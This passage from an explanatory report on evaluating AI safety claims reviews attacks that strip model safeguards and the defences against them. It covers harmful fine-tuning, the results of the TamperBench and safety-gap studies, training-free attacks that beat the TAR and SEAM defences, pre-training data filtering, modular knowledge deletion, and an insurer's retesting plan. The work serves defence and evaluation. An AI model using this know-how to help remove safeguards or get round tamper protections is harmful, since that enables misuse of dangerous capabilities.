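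The client should also decide in advance which measure counts. Nasr and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.3 70B before and after the Meta-SecAlign training show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack succeeds | 35% | 5% |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |

A provider could use the first row to advertise an 86% reduction in successful attacks, while a critic could use the second to call the training nearly worthless. The third row is the most useful to a client that can detect and block repeated attempts, because it shows that the attacker needed between two and three times as many attempts. If the client can't detect them, having to make 37 queries will hardly slow an attacker.

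## Whether hardening survives fine-tuning and open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. The developer's hosted filters and account bans don't affect private copies, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. The UK AI Security Institute adds that the developer permanently loses the ability to control access or withdraw the model.

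The written summary of Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives a December 2025 AISI estimate that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The estimate presumably compares how long AISI's own experts needed, a measure Davies uses throughout the talk and calls "pretty rough". The summary doesn't name the models or the type of harm. If a closed model takes five hours to break, the ratio implies 20 minutes for an open one, but Davies's team broke a closed model in 10 minutes where its defences were thin, so the ratio can't hold everywhere. The estimate also covers only the first success, after which other people can download the altered copy.

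### Deliberate removal

Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which researchers overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful training examples, for 20 cents. Llama 2 Chat took similar effort. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent this attack if customers can fine-tune the model.

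Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. They tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can look successful while ruining the model. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the team optimized for harmfulness alone.

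Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Larger models weren't more resistant. In a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 under one type of attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Hossain's group tested Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models, which are no longer the strongest available. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report from November, covers newer models as released. On 194 malicious tasks for agents, GLM-5.2 gave actionable help with about 23%, Kimi K3 with 25% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 35%, so an attacker could get help with some of the tasks without tampering with the models.

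### The safety gap

FAR.AI uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this ability by multiplying two scores:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or cyber attacks. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The team multiplied accuracy by compliance both before and after removing the safeguards, and the safety gap is the difference between the two products.

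In the Llama 3 family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the model with one billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%.

Suppose a small model and a large model each comply with 4% of requests before their safeguards are removed and 95% after. If the small model's accuracy is 55%, its score, compliance multiplied by accuracy, rises from 0.02 to 0.52, a gap of 0.50. If the large model's accuracy is 85%, its score rises from 0.03 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. A test of the models as released would find almost no difference between them. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the only two families they tested.

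The measure is crude. A model that guessed on every four-option knowledge question and refused none would still score about 0.25. A model that can answer harmless questions may also be unable to guide someone through a dangerous procedure. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 30 points, though larger models lost less and another removal method caused almost no loss. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, notes that the toolkit has only two removal methods and small datasets, so its results may understate what a more thorough attacker could get from a model.

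Developers that plan to publish weights should still measure the gap, but Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so.

### Accidental loss

A client can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a library for finding and repairing this kind of damage, reports a test in which Llama 3.2 3B was fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The share of harmful requests the model refused on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical questions hardly moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a client that checked only that score would have approved the model.

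A larger model doesn't necessarily keep more of its safety after fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score of the 8B model fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of the 32B model fell from 6.40 to 4.85, which is below the 8B model's original score.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical model family, became consistently safer after fine-tuning, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. How a client fine-tunes a model matters, but the comparison doesn't show what UltraMedical's developers did right.

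Ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals partly because it rewards a model for matching the client's examples. If none of them is a refusal, nothing in the training preserves refusals. It is less clear why refusals fade when other abilities survive. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys several explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the network, so a slight change can undo it. Another is that particular features of the client's data cause the loss. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, which would also explain why developers can often restore refusals afterwards.

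Repairs so far are partial. In the clinical experiment, one method that edits the weights directly raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half the loss, and kept medical accuracy at 50.0%. In a separate run at full strength, the same method cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. A client therefore has to retest both refusals and accuracy after a repair.

### Training a model to resist tampering

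Some developers try to make refusals survive further training. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, ties harmful and useful abilities together so that training the model for harm also ruins its useful abilities. Stanford researchers had built an early "self-destructing" model of this kind by 2023.

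The best evidence for such defences comes from tests against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, against an attack that used at most 64 training steps (updates to the weights) and data that was 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B from 0.35 to 0.26. Such defences might therefore help a client whose data contains a few bad examples.

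Hardening offers less protection against determined attackers. Under a full-strength attack, models defended with Booster or a version of TAR still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82, however the team tuned the defences. A version of Llama 3 8B released by TAR's own developers did somewhat better, and its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, a loss few clients would accept.

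Developers have often reported that these defences resist thousands of steps of harmful training. A review cited by Hossain's group found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

An attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that involve no training. On one set of harmful requests, one attack raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. The team counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants worked, which exaggerates the strength of a single variant, but ten well-chosen variants kept about 85% of the full success rate on average. TAR and SEAM are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, but the model already had the harmful knowledge from pre-training.

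### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats in the first place. They removed related documents from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless ones back during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

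The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on test questions about dual-use biology and about as well on other subjects. They still resisted relearning the missing subject after the team fine-tuned them on it for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change their scores on the dangerous subject, but it quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. This is the strongest result for any of the lasting protections, and it covers accidental loss of protection as well as deliberate attacks.

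Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Someone who can find a single fact may gain little from a model that repeats it, but they could gain more from a capable agent that combines fifty papers into a plan.

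Each attack in the test also used only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and a well-funded group could use far more. The questions were a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and even the unfiltered model answered only about half of them correctly. A stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the biology that remains.

### Knowledge in parts that can be deleted

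Filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but five models would cost five times as much to train. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, which adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the training data is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned about virology. A developer could delete it before publishing the weights, or keep it on its own servers for users it has verified.

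Roland and colleagues measure the result with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 means that, once a module is deleted, the model predicts text on that module's subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, GRAM came close to filtering. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the deleted subjects compared with 0.85. This is the best argument for the method, because real training data is rarely labelled perfectly.

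A ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, though. Some of it reflects general language skill, which helps a model predict text on any subject, and the team didn't measure how well the models could carry out dangerous tasks. The relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, so GRAM's resistance to a serious attempt is unknown. The team also didn't check whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial chat model goes through. Some dual-use subjects may also be too closely tied to useful ones to separate.

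Filtering and GRAM both have to happen during pre-training, so a client can buy a model that has been through them but can't add either one later.

### A firm that fine-tunes a model and changes its host

Suppose an insurer buys a hardened open-weight model to answer customers' questions. The seller tested the model on its own service, with filters on inputs and outputs. The insurer then fine-tunes it on 8,000 past conversations and moves it to a cheaper host without filters.

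The seller's report might give an overall failure rate of 1.3%, because the model alone failed to refuse 13% of harmful requests and the filters stopped nine in ten of those. If fine-tuning does as much damage as it did to the clinical model, the insurer's version will fail to refuse 42.5%. The new host has no filters, so the system would fail about 33 times as often as the report suggests. Adding a filter that also stopped nine in ten would lower the rate to about 4%, roughly three times the reported figure.

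| Result in the seller's report | Does it still apply? | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success through the seller's service | No | Attack the new system as customers will reach it, adaptively as well as with the old prompts |
| Refusals by the model alone | Only as a baseline | Rerun on the fine-tuned model |
| Over-refusal | No | Rerun with harmless questions from real customers |
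| Resistance to indirect prompt injection | No | Rerun with the insurer's own tools and documents |
| Leaks of training data | Only for the seller's data, and not with certainty | Repeat a sample, and test for leaks of the 8,000 conversations |
| Ignorance of a subject filtered out in pre-training | Probably, if the new data doesn't cover it | Run a short check, and a full one if the model gets a search tool |
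| Performance of the seller's filters | Only if the insurer keeps them | Test any replacement |

If the insurer had changed only the host, it could have kept the results for the model alone, provided that the new host ran the same weights at the same precision with the same settings and system prompt. It can't rely on those results after fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Likewise, the gain Alice announced after AI21 post-trained NVIDIA's Nemotron model might not carry over to a copy that a customer trained further.

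The insurer should run the original model and the fine-tuned one side by side on the new host, first without a filter and then with one. If only the fine-tuned model does badly, the training caused the problem, and the insurer can add refusals to its fine-tuning data or try to repair the model. If both do badly, the host's settings or the missing filters are the more likely cause.

Results from one training run may also be misleading. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and testing, across the settings users can change. If three runs on the same data produced models that refused 84%, 79% and 58% of harmful requests, the insurer could deploy the first model but would have to test every later update before trusting it.

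The insurer can skip tests of deliberate tampering as long as its customers only type questions into a website. It would need those tests if it published its version of the model or let business partners train it further.
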